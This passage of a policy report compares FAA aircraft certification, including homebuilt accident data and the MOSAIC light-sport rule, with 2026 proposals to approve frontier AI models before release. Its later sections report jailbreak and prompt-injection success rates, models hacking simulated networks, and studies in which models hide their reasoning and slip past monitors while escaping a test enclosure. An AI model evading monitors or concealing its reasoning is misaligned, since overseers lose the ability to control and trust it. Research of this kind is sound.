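| Failure of the engine or another system | 1.27 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Everything else | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Total | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.71 |

Half of the difference comes from loss of control and almost 30 percent from equipment that failed.

Builders' mistakes caused most of the equipment failures. The NTSB investigated all 224 homebuilt accidents of 2011 in detail and found loose spark plugs, an oil line that had rubbed against a badly placed clamp and a wrongly fitted coolant hose. The choice of engine seems to have mattered too. Engine failure caused about 38 percent of the accidents in airplanes with converted car engines, 27 percent in those with uncertified aircraft engines and 20 percent in those with certified engines. These are shares of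 accidents, not failure rates per flight hour, and some of the certified engines failed because of poor installation or maintenance.

Canada required builders to test the fuel system before the first flight and report the results. The NTSB asked the FAA to adopt the same requirement. This was one of its 16 recommendations, 12 to the FAA and four to EAA. A fuel test is far less burdensome than type certification, and it addresses one of the most common causes of homebuilt accidents.

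### How much comes from the pilot

Pilots who had accidents in homebuilt aircraft between 2001 and 2010 had more flying experience overall than those in the factory-built group, with a median of 1,000 hours compared with 810. But they had less experience in the type of aircraft they crashed, with 61 hours compared with 152.

About 9 percent of homebuilts in accidents had flown less than 10 hours, compared with 0.3 percent of factory-built aircraft in accidents. AOPA's *NTSB issues amateur-built aircraft safety recommendations* reports that the safety gap was widest on the first flight and in a new pilot's early hours. Factories have professional pilots do this risky test flying before customers take delivery.

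Test flying does not explain the whole gap, though. If we exclude every accident in an aircraft's first 40 hours but still count those hours as flown, which favors the homebuilts, the 2010 figures still give them about 17.4 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 9.4 for the factory-built group.

Buying a used homebuilt is also risky. In 2011, 10 homebuilts crashed on their first flight, and 14 crashed on the first flight after a sale, five of them fatally. The new owner has to learn an airplane that may handle unlike any other, often without a proper manual, because many builders never write one.

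Secondhand airplanes made up 55 percent of the homebuilts in accidents in 2011 but only 27 percent of the finished homebuilts in EAA's survey. Taken at face value, those figures imply that a secondhand homebuilt was about three times as likely to have an accident as one still owned by its builder. But builders may have been more likely to answer a survey from a builders' association, and the NTSB concluded that it could not tell whether secondhand owners faced a higher risk.

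Training should help with unfamiliar handling, but the evidence for it is weaker than the NTSB suggested. The NTSB concluded that untrained pilots were overrepresented in the 2011 accidents, but it compared the share of builders who had trained with the share of accident pilots who were known to have been required to train. In the survey, 58 percent of builders had trained for their new airplane before flying it, while investigators found a training requirement, usually from an insurer, for only 8 percent of the accident pilots.

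The limits on use, which were meant to keep paying customers out of homebuilts, also made it harder for pilots to get training in flying them safely. An instructor who owned a homebuilt could not charge students for using it without a special letter from the FAA, and FAA offices handled requests for these letters inconsistently.

Loss-of-control accidents are the hardest to attribute to either the pilot or the aircraft. Pilots' unfamiliarity with the plane is partly responsible, but homebuilts also don't have to meet any standard for stall behavior. Nobody has compared similar pilots in certified and uncertified versions of the same design, which would help separate the two factors. The accident figures therefore show that flying a homebuilt is much more dangerous, but not that type certification would remove most of the danger.

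### Light-sport aircraft since 2004

In 2004 the FAA created the light-sport category for small, slow, factory-built aircraft. A land-based light-sport airplane could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, about half as much as a new Cessna 172, and seat two people. It could fly no faster than 120 knots, had to stall at 45 knots or less with its flaps up, and had to have fixed landing gear and a single piston engine.

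The maker of a light-sport aircraft signs a statement that it meets an ASTM standard accepted by the FAA, and promises to monitor the design and correct safety problems. The FAA inspects each finished aircraft but approves neither the design nor the factory. The agency introduced a sport pilot certificate at the same time as these rules. It takes less training than a private pilot's certificate and lets the holder use a driver's license in place of a medical examination.

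Much depends on whether the makers' statements are true. In a 2010 assessment, the FAA found that most of the light-sport makers it visited could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had declared. In 2009 the NTSB had asked the FAA to ground the Zodiac CH 601 XL, a two-seater sold both as a kit and as a finished light-sport airplane, after several broke up in flight. The NTSB blamed flutter, a vibration that airflow amplifies until the structure fails. The design needed changes whether a factory or an amateur had built the airplane, so amateur workmanship was not at fault.

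A lighter approval process did not guarantee sales either. Cessna entered the market with the two-seat Skycatcher, announced in 2007 at $109,500. Two prototypes crashed in spin tests, and Cessna redesigned the tail before customers received any aircraft. The price later rose to about $150,000, and Cessna gave up on the Skycatcher after delivering fewer than 200.

The FAA's 2023 proposal to expand the light-sport category, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), stated that since 2011 the fatal accident rate of light-sport aircraft had been between those of experimental and certified aircraft. The FAA argued that this validated the 2004 rules, and Aviation Safety's *Is MOSAIC In Your Future?* (2023) notes that the agency had intended the category to fall between the two. In a comment on the proposal, Meredith Holladay called the data limited and skewed to support the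 agency's case.

Even if the order is right, the amount of scrutiny may not be the cause. Light-sport aircraft have no amateur builders, which should make them safer than homebuilts whatever standard they meet. They also stall at low speeds and are often used for training, both of which tend to make accidents less deadly. But some of their pilots have little training or have not had a recent medical examination. The NTSB found that more homebuilt accidents involved pilots without medical certificates after 2004, but it did not determine whether those pilots were at greater risk.

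### The safety continuum and the 2025 rule

The FAA examines an aircraft more thoroughly the more its use exposes the public to risk, an approach the agency calls the safety continuum. The FAA's final rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), usually known as MOSAIC, applies this approach to light-sport aircraft. The table is based on the FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025).

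| | Homebuilt | Light-sport, 2004 rules | Light-sport, new rules | Small type-certificated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | No limit | 2 | 4 in airplanes | Up to 19 passengers |
| Maximum weight | No limit | 1,320 pounds on land | No limit | 19,000 pounds |
| Maximum speed | No limit | 120 knots | 250 knots | No fixed limit |
| Stall speed of airplanes | No limit | 45 knots, flaps up | 61 knots, flaps down | No fixed limit |
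| FAA design approval | None | None | None | Type certificate |
| Passengers for hire | No | No | No | Yes |
| FAA's rating of exposure to risk | Very low to low | Low | Low | Low to medium |

The old weight limit hindered designs and equipment that would have made flying safer, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. Stronger seats, sturdier landing gear or a parachute all left less weight for people and fuel. Stall speed is more closely related to the danger than weight is, because it largely determines how fast an airplane hits the ground. The new rules also allow electric motors, turbines and retractable landing gear. They add a designation for aircraft with simplified controls, which must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances whatever the pilot does.

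Makers still declare compliance themselves, but the people who assess a design must now be trained to do so, and whoever signs the compliance statement must be trained and certified. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency, if it has the resources, may audit a maker when the maker delivers the first aircraft of a model. Outside audits are voluntary. The agency advises buyers to ask makers for their audit reports and training records.

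Under the rule, every light-sport aircraft delivered from July 24, 2026 has to meet the new standards, including new copies of existing models. Aircraft already in service keep their certificates under the old limits. Because a light-sport maker has no type certificate, it cannot keep building to the rules of an earlier decade, as Cessna can with the 172.

### Whether lighter approval draws people away from homebuilts

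The FAA expects part of the safety gain to come from people changing what they buy. Its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* page lists several intended outcomes, including making light-sport aircraft more attractive than aircraft lower on the safety continuum, which are mainly homebuilts. AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here* predicts that the new factory models will compete directly with fast homebuilts, which the old weight and speed limits had prevented. The FAA is applying Huber's test here by comparing the new product with the one buyers would otherwise choose.

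But the new aircraft could also attract people who would otherwise buy certified airplanes, so the effect on safety depends on how many buyers come from each group. In 2010, the fatal accident rate was 5.27 for homebuilts and 1.56 for the factory-built group. If the new light-sport aircraft had a rate halfway between, about 3.4, each person who switched from a homebuilt would reduce the risk by as much as each person who switched from a certified airplane would increase it. If the rate were 2.0, a switch from a homebuilt would reduce the risk by over seven times as much as a switch from a certified airplane would increase it.

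These figures hold only if the risk comes from the aircraft and not from the person flying it. Switching from a homebuilt should remove most of the builder's mistakes and would give the pilot a proper manual and an airplane that handles like others of its model, but it would not change the pilot's habits. Pilots who would otherwise have flown a 50-year-old certified airplane might also gain more safety from a new cockpit and better seats than they lost from less stringent approval.

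People who enjoy building airplanes may not want a finished one. Owners who bought their homebuilts secondhand did not build them, but in EAA's survey only 4 percent of these owners gave cost as their main reason for buying and 2 percent gave performance. If those answers are a good guide, a cheaper or faster factory airplane will attract few of these owners.

The old safety record is also weak evidence about the safety of the aircraft that the new rules allow. An airplane that hits the ground at 61 knots, the new limit on stall speed, carries 84 percent more energy per pound than one that hits at 45, the old limit. The real difference is larger, because the FAA measured the old limit with the flaps up, and an airplane can stall more slowly with them down. Yet the FAA rates the exposure to risk as low under both sets of rules.

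Industry groups wanted a higher stall-speed limit than the FAA first proposed. In *Comments to FAA–2023–1377* (2024), the AEA and ARSA, which represent avionics shops and repair stations, objected that the agency had long defended a stall speed more than 10 percent higher as safe for general aviation. The FAA received over 1,300 comments and raised its limits in response, according to FLYING's *FAA Finalizes Major Overhaul of Light Sport Aircraft Rules*. The final stall-speed limit of 61 knots matches the one Part 23 long used for single-engine airplanes.

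The FAA also no longer requires owners of light-sport aircraft to follow the safety directives that makers issue, which AIN (2025) called a big change. Owners still have to obey the FAA's own airworthiness directives, so a maker that finds a dangerous fault must now persuade either the owners to fix it or the FAA to order them to. Owners of certified airplanes have never had to follow makers' bulletins either, but the FAA had examined the design of those airplanes before anyone flew them.

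### The first year of MOSAIC

Since October 22, 2025, when parts of the rule took effect, sport pilots have been allowed to fly airplanes with up to four seats that stall at 59 knots or less with the flaps up, though they may still carry only one passenger. Gleim Aviation (2026), a pilot-training company, points out that this includes ordinary certified airplanes, and the Cessna 172 easily qualifies. The rule was meant partly to bring new designs to market, but its first effect was to give more pilots access to old ones. That should support the price of used airplanes and keep some flying longer. It may also improve safety if those pilots would otherwise have flown homebuilts, given the homebuilt accident record.

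The rules for new aircraft followed on July 24, 2026. AOPA named the GoGetAir G750, which was too heavy for the old limits, as a model that could qualify from that date. A maker with a new model has to give the FAA six months' notice or more ahead of its first delivery, so it will probably be years before enough of these aircraft are flying to produce a useful accident rate.

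## Proposals to approve frontier AI models before release

Developers in the United States can release a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable of its time, without first obtaining anything like a type certificate. On June 10, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a system modeled on the FAA. Two days later, the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. By the end of the year, the government had an unpublished framework for reviewing new models, and the largest developers had promised to hire outside auditors.

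### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's provisions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety tests. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so an early law could have imposed pointless tests and missed the worst risks. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, turned out to pose serious cybersecurity risks.

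Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The FAA makes some findings itself and leaves many others to specialists employed by the manufacturer.

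Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a list of recommended provisions that a legislature would have to turn into a bill. They cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and a summary of test results when they release a more capable model. An independent evaluator would get access to the models and the unredacted reports and publish a review.

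The framework is milder than Amodei's essay, which wanted models to pass tests as airplanes do, because it does not require developers to get permission before release. The test results are published with the model, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old. A government agency could intervene afterward if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the reports or the review found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers could require the agency to seek a remedy in court and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

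Anthropic's proposal is closer to what Huber calls standard setting than to screening. The nearest match in aviation is the light-sport category, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, though Anthropic would require outside review.

One suggested remedy, barring a developer from releasing new models until it corrects a violation, could keep older models in use longer. The developer's existing models would stay on sale, and Anthropic would allow restrictions on them only in extreme cases. If the violation was a late report and the next model was safer than the current one, the penalty would keep users on the less safe model.

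### A scheme copied from the type certificate

*Certified Safe* (2024) follows the FAA's process much more closely. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would review any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The review has four main steps:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorization. It describes the model and the training schedule, predicts how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, and shows that its safety measures and data centers are adequate for a model of that ability. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
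2. During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it must revise its predictions, and the board can pause the training.
3. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer write a certification basis, which lists the requirements for this particular model, and a plan for testing each one. The agency adds special conditions for novel features. A model that can browse the internet by itself might have to show that it obeys websites' instructions to automated visitors.
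4. After training, the developer runs the tests and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card stating how the developer may release it and what safety measures it must maintain.

The agency would step in earlier than the FAA does. A company can build a prototype airplane without FAA approval of its design, but *Certified Safe* treats an unreleased model as dangerous because someone could steal it or the developer could use it internally. Writing the requirements during training would also save some of the months that aircraft makers spend planning before they test.

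The certification basis would be the hardest part to write. The FAA can require a twin-engine airliner to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and an engineer can measure that. *Certified Safe* asks for equally testable requirements that together show a model is safe, but does not supply them. It also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles.

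When the FAA moved toward broad requirements for small airplanes in 2017, manufacturers could still follow most of its old detailed rules. AI developers would have no comparable set of detailed rules to follow.

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP exempted every model that existed when *Certified Safe* appeared. All of them could have stayed in use without review, whereas the Cessna 172 had passed the rules of its day. A fixed threshold also exempts more capable models over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. *Certified Safe* cites a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

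### What the US government did in 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Developers would voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it authorized no mandatory licensing or preclearance. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would need this kind of benchmark, a government test of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

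On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The government let both models return on July 1. Until then, Fable's users probably turned to an earlier model or a competitor's.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

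Many commentators concluded that the voluntary system was mandatory in practice. Adam Conner argued this in two articles, one for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and one for the legal site Lawfare. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also called the order a de facto preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this version "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

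The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argued that export rules were a poor fit, partly because the Commerce Department had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In May 2025 the department had also rescinded a rule that would have put model weights (a model's parameters) on its control list.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can read the rules before it starts a design and knows which version applies. Some secrecy may be necessary, since developers could train a model to pass a published hacking test, but a company cannot design for requirements it has not seen.

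At the end of September the government added a four-point plan of internal controls and independent audits, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as continued self-regulation. On December 3 the companies and the administration set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is not binding, so it gives no auditor the power to stop a release.

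*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would provide for licensed outside assessors to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks are adequate. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The assessors would review the developer as a whole instead of each model, somewhat as an FAA production certificate covers a factory's quality system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the toughest state proposals made little progress, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

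### How the European Union treats models already on the market

The EU's AI Act does not require approval of general-purpose models before release either. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

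A provider that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 gets a deadline of August 2, 2027 to comply instead of a permanent exemption. If the FAA had set a similar deadline for its 1988 seat rule, Cessna would have had to put the 172 through both crash tests within a few years or stop building it. The AI deadline may lead companies to retire old models, since withdrawing a model before then avoids the cost of making it comply.

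Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its provider trains further generally remains the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training for a particular purpose, uses far less.

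Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to a model's danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards. The FAA has a similar problem deciding which changes to an aircraft are significant.

For AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, the Act comes closer to the FAA's approach. It exempts systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The rules were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

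### Where approval fits AI badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the idea by comparing it with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argue that it works for drugs because of conditions that AI does not yet meet.

A drug is a particular molecule, and a supplemental type certificate covers one defined modification to an aircraft, so it is clear what the regulator approved in each case. An AI model, however, can change after release, when its developer or a customer retrains it or builds software around it.

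Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They look for harms such as liver damage and estimate their likelihood from trials on many patients. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and testers tend to look only for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests of financial companies before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use. Aviation regulators have more evidence to learn from, since investigators have studied crashes for decades.

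A regulator also needs to see the tests. Developers train and test models in-house and have reasons to keep the details private. Even the FDA has trouble with follow-up. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI.

Approval rules may be easier to enforce because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centers could detect it. Few companies can afford this training, and Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms. Approval would work less well if training became cheaper or if laboratories operated in countries with weaker rules.

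Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to act against products only after they were on sale. It gained the power to review products before sale in the 1930s and to demand proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. Reporting rules and incident records could prepare AI regulators in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that a severe accident could happen before regulators have learned enough.

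Anthropic admits in its proposal that no mature system of independent evaluators exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a rival plan from OpenAI, found that the plan left the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors mostly undeveloped. A similar shortage slowed the FAA after 2017, despite its decades of experience.

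Carpenter and Ezell also describe an incentive that could make approval work better for AI than it did for light aircraft. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review its next one. AI developers seem to be in the same position, but Cessna was not, because it could keep selling a design from the 1950s.

### Delay, incumbents and speech

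*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, responds to Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who had suggested that AI companies should prove new models safe "just like an FDA drug". It points out that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Like Huber, it argues that regulators are too cautious because nobody blames them for the harm that delay causes.

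The harm from a delay depends on how long a product stays current. *Out of Control* says that AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent of that time, and a two-year wait, like the one an applicant reported under the 2017 aircraft rules, would outlast the model. Cirrus spent about four years certifying the SR20 but has sold it for more than 25 years since. AI developers would therefore need a much faster review than aircraft makers get.

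Amodei accepts the critics' argument for drugs. In the same essay he calls for faster approval of medicines, which typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, because AI may make new drugs safer and more predictable than regulators assume. He treats AI models differently because he expects them to create new dangers quickly, with no past experience to draw on. That reply is weaker if each new model is also safer than the one it replaces, because delay would then reduce safety as well as convenience.

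Critics also suspect that approval would protect the largest companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Light aircraft offer some support for this worry, since the cost of approval there is hardest for newcomers to bear. If testing and reporting AI models cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million from AI and 40 percent for one earning $50 million.

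Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the second company unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research. *Certified Safe* has no revenue threshold and suggests subsidies for smaller firms instead. But if small companies are exempt, one with little revenue could train a dangerous model and face no outside tests.

Some objections are constitutional. *Out of Control* argues that requiring government approval before a text-generating system is released restrains speech in advance, which US courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI could slow US innovation and help Chinese developers.

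Supporters of approval usually mean the airlines when they point to aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* cites two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Amodei's essay, however, refers to airplanes in general.

Light aircraft also need type certificates, yet more than 250 people a year die in general aviation. Airlines are safer largely because of how they operate, with professional crews and strict maintenance. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how much safety comes from approving designs, but it suggests that controls on how people use a model after release may matter as much as tests beforehand.

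### The proposals beside the aircraft rules

| | What needs approval | Where the tests come from | Who tests | Earlier products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rules for small airplanes | Each design | Broad federal rules, with industry standards for the detail | The manufacturer, with checks by the FAA | Keep their approval; the FAA can order fixes |
| Anthropic | Nothing in advance | Four risk areas in law, methods left open | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Included in risk reports; limits in extreme cases |
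| *Certified Safe* | The training run, then the model | Federal rules plus requirements for each model | The developer, with checks by an agency | Exempt if below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| US practice in 2026 | Nothing formally | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework | The government, and soon outside auditors | The government has forced a withdrawal |
| EU AI Act | Nothing in advance | General duties in law, with a code of practice for the detail | The provider; the Commission can also evaluate | Must comply by August 2027 |

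Of these, only *Certified Safe* would require developers to get formal approval for each large model. It also exempts older models most completely, so it carries the greatest risk of entrenchment. The others cover at least some existing models. Applying new rules to existing models is easier than applying them to existing aircraft, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, while the FAA has to rely on thousands of owners to modify their airplanes.

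Anthropic's provisions also contain a version of Huber's test, which compares a new product with the one it would replace. A developer would have to publish new test results only if a model was materially more capable than its earlier models in a risk area, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. It could therefore release an equally capable replacement with better safeguards without publishing new results. A company certifying a new four-seater does not face fewer requirements because its aircraft is safer than the Cessna 172.

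None of these rules can fully control the use of an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. A regulator can stop the developer from distributing it, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

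## Whether newer AI models are safer and how long older ones stay in use

Strict approval keeps people on less safe products only if the newer product is safer and people keep using the older one while they wait. The wait matters for light airplanes because owners keep them for decades, although the Cessna 172 is an old design with a good safety record. AI models differ in that newer ones are generally harder to misuse but can do more damage when someone does misuse them. Developers also usually withdraw a model within one to two and a half years.

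### Where newer models have improved

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to help with something its developer has trained it to refuse. A "universal" jailbreak gets around a model's safety rules in general. In December 2025 the UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in newer models, up from minutes in the previous generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

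OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks that ask for help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If every try had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59 percent of the time against Astra and almost always against Sol. Real tries are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers risky, which should stop some attackers early. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its safety overview. If the 91.5 percent comes largely from familiar attacks, Astra may do worse against new ones.

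Models that browse the web face a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to follow. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that these attacks succeeded against its browser agent 23.6 percent of the time without special defenses and 11.2 percent with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some of the improvement came from filters around the model, which a developer can also add to older models, much as a shop can fit a new instrument to an old airplane.

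Newer models have not always made fewer false statements. When OpenAI tested its models with questions about people in April 2025, its new o3 model gave false answers 33 percent of the time, twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. Four months later the company reported that, on a different test, GPT-5's answers were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. By Huber's test, which compares a new product with the one it replaces, o3 would have failed on false statements, although it reasoned better than o1.

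### Where newer models have become more dangerous

Hacking is the clearest case of a growing risk. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute has since built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in.

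| Model | Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a customer could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats matter more for predicting attacks on real companies than for comparing the models with each other.

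Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rates in simulated network attacks were 100 percent for Astra and 94 percent for Sol, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities they were 100 and 85 percent. These tasks were already fairly easy for Sol, leaving little room for improvement. The two models were almost equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had strong defenses too, so either the finding depends on what counts as fully hardened, or the models can now sometimes break into such targets.

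OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" on its own scale of models' hacking ability. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its results supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

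Better safeguards make a newer model safer, but greater ability makes it more dangerous when those safeguards fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into Zero Energy, so an attacker targeting a similarly well-defended network would have gained nothing by getting past its safeguards. Astra refuses far more often, but once its safeguards fail it will probably get in. For attacks that both models can carry out, Astra is safer because it refuses more often.

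Newer models are also becoming harder to supervise. Developers often have one AI model watch another's actions and written reasoning so that they can block a harmful step. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make this possible, using the AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers the same work, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests measure what a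 model can do on request, not how often it tries to avoid supervision on its own. But a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning can supervise an older model more easily.

### How long developers keep a model available

Most frontier models run on computers the developer controls or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. When the developer retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI give the retirement dates.

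| Model | Date of the version | Date of withdrawal | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
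| GPT-4o (second version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |

*OpenAI's withdrawal dates are scheduled. The months run from the date in the model's name, which can be a few weeks before release.*

AI models stay in use for a median of 16 months, and Anthropic's have recently lasted little more than a year. The average single-engine piston airplane in the United States is more than 50 years old.

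Some customers can keep an old model for longer. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on its Bedrock service, as Google does for the Claude models it manages. OpenAI sometimes sells a customer dedicated computers to run a model after its shutdown. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, though it can move faster for safety reasons.

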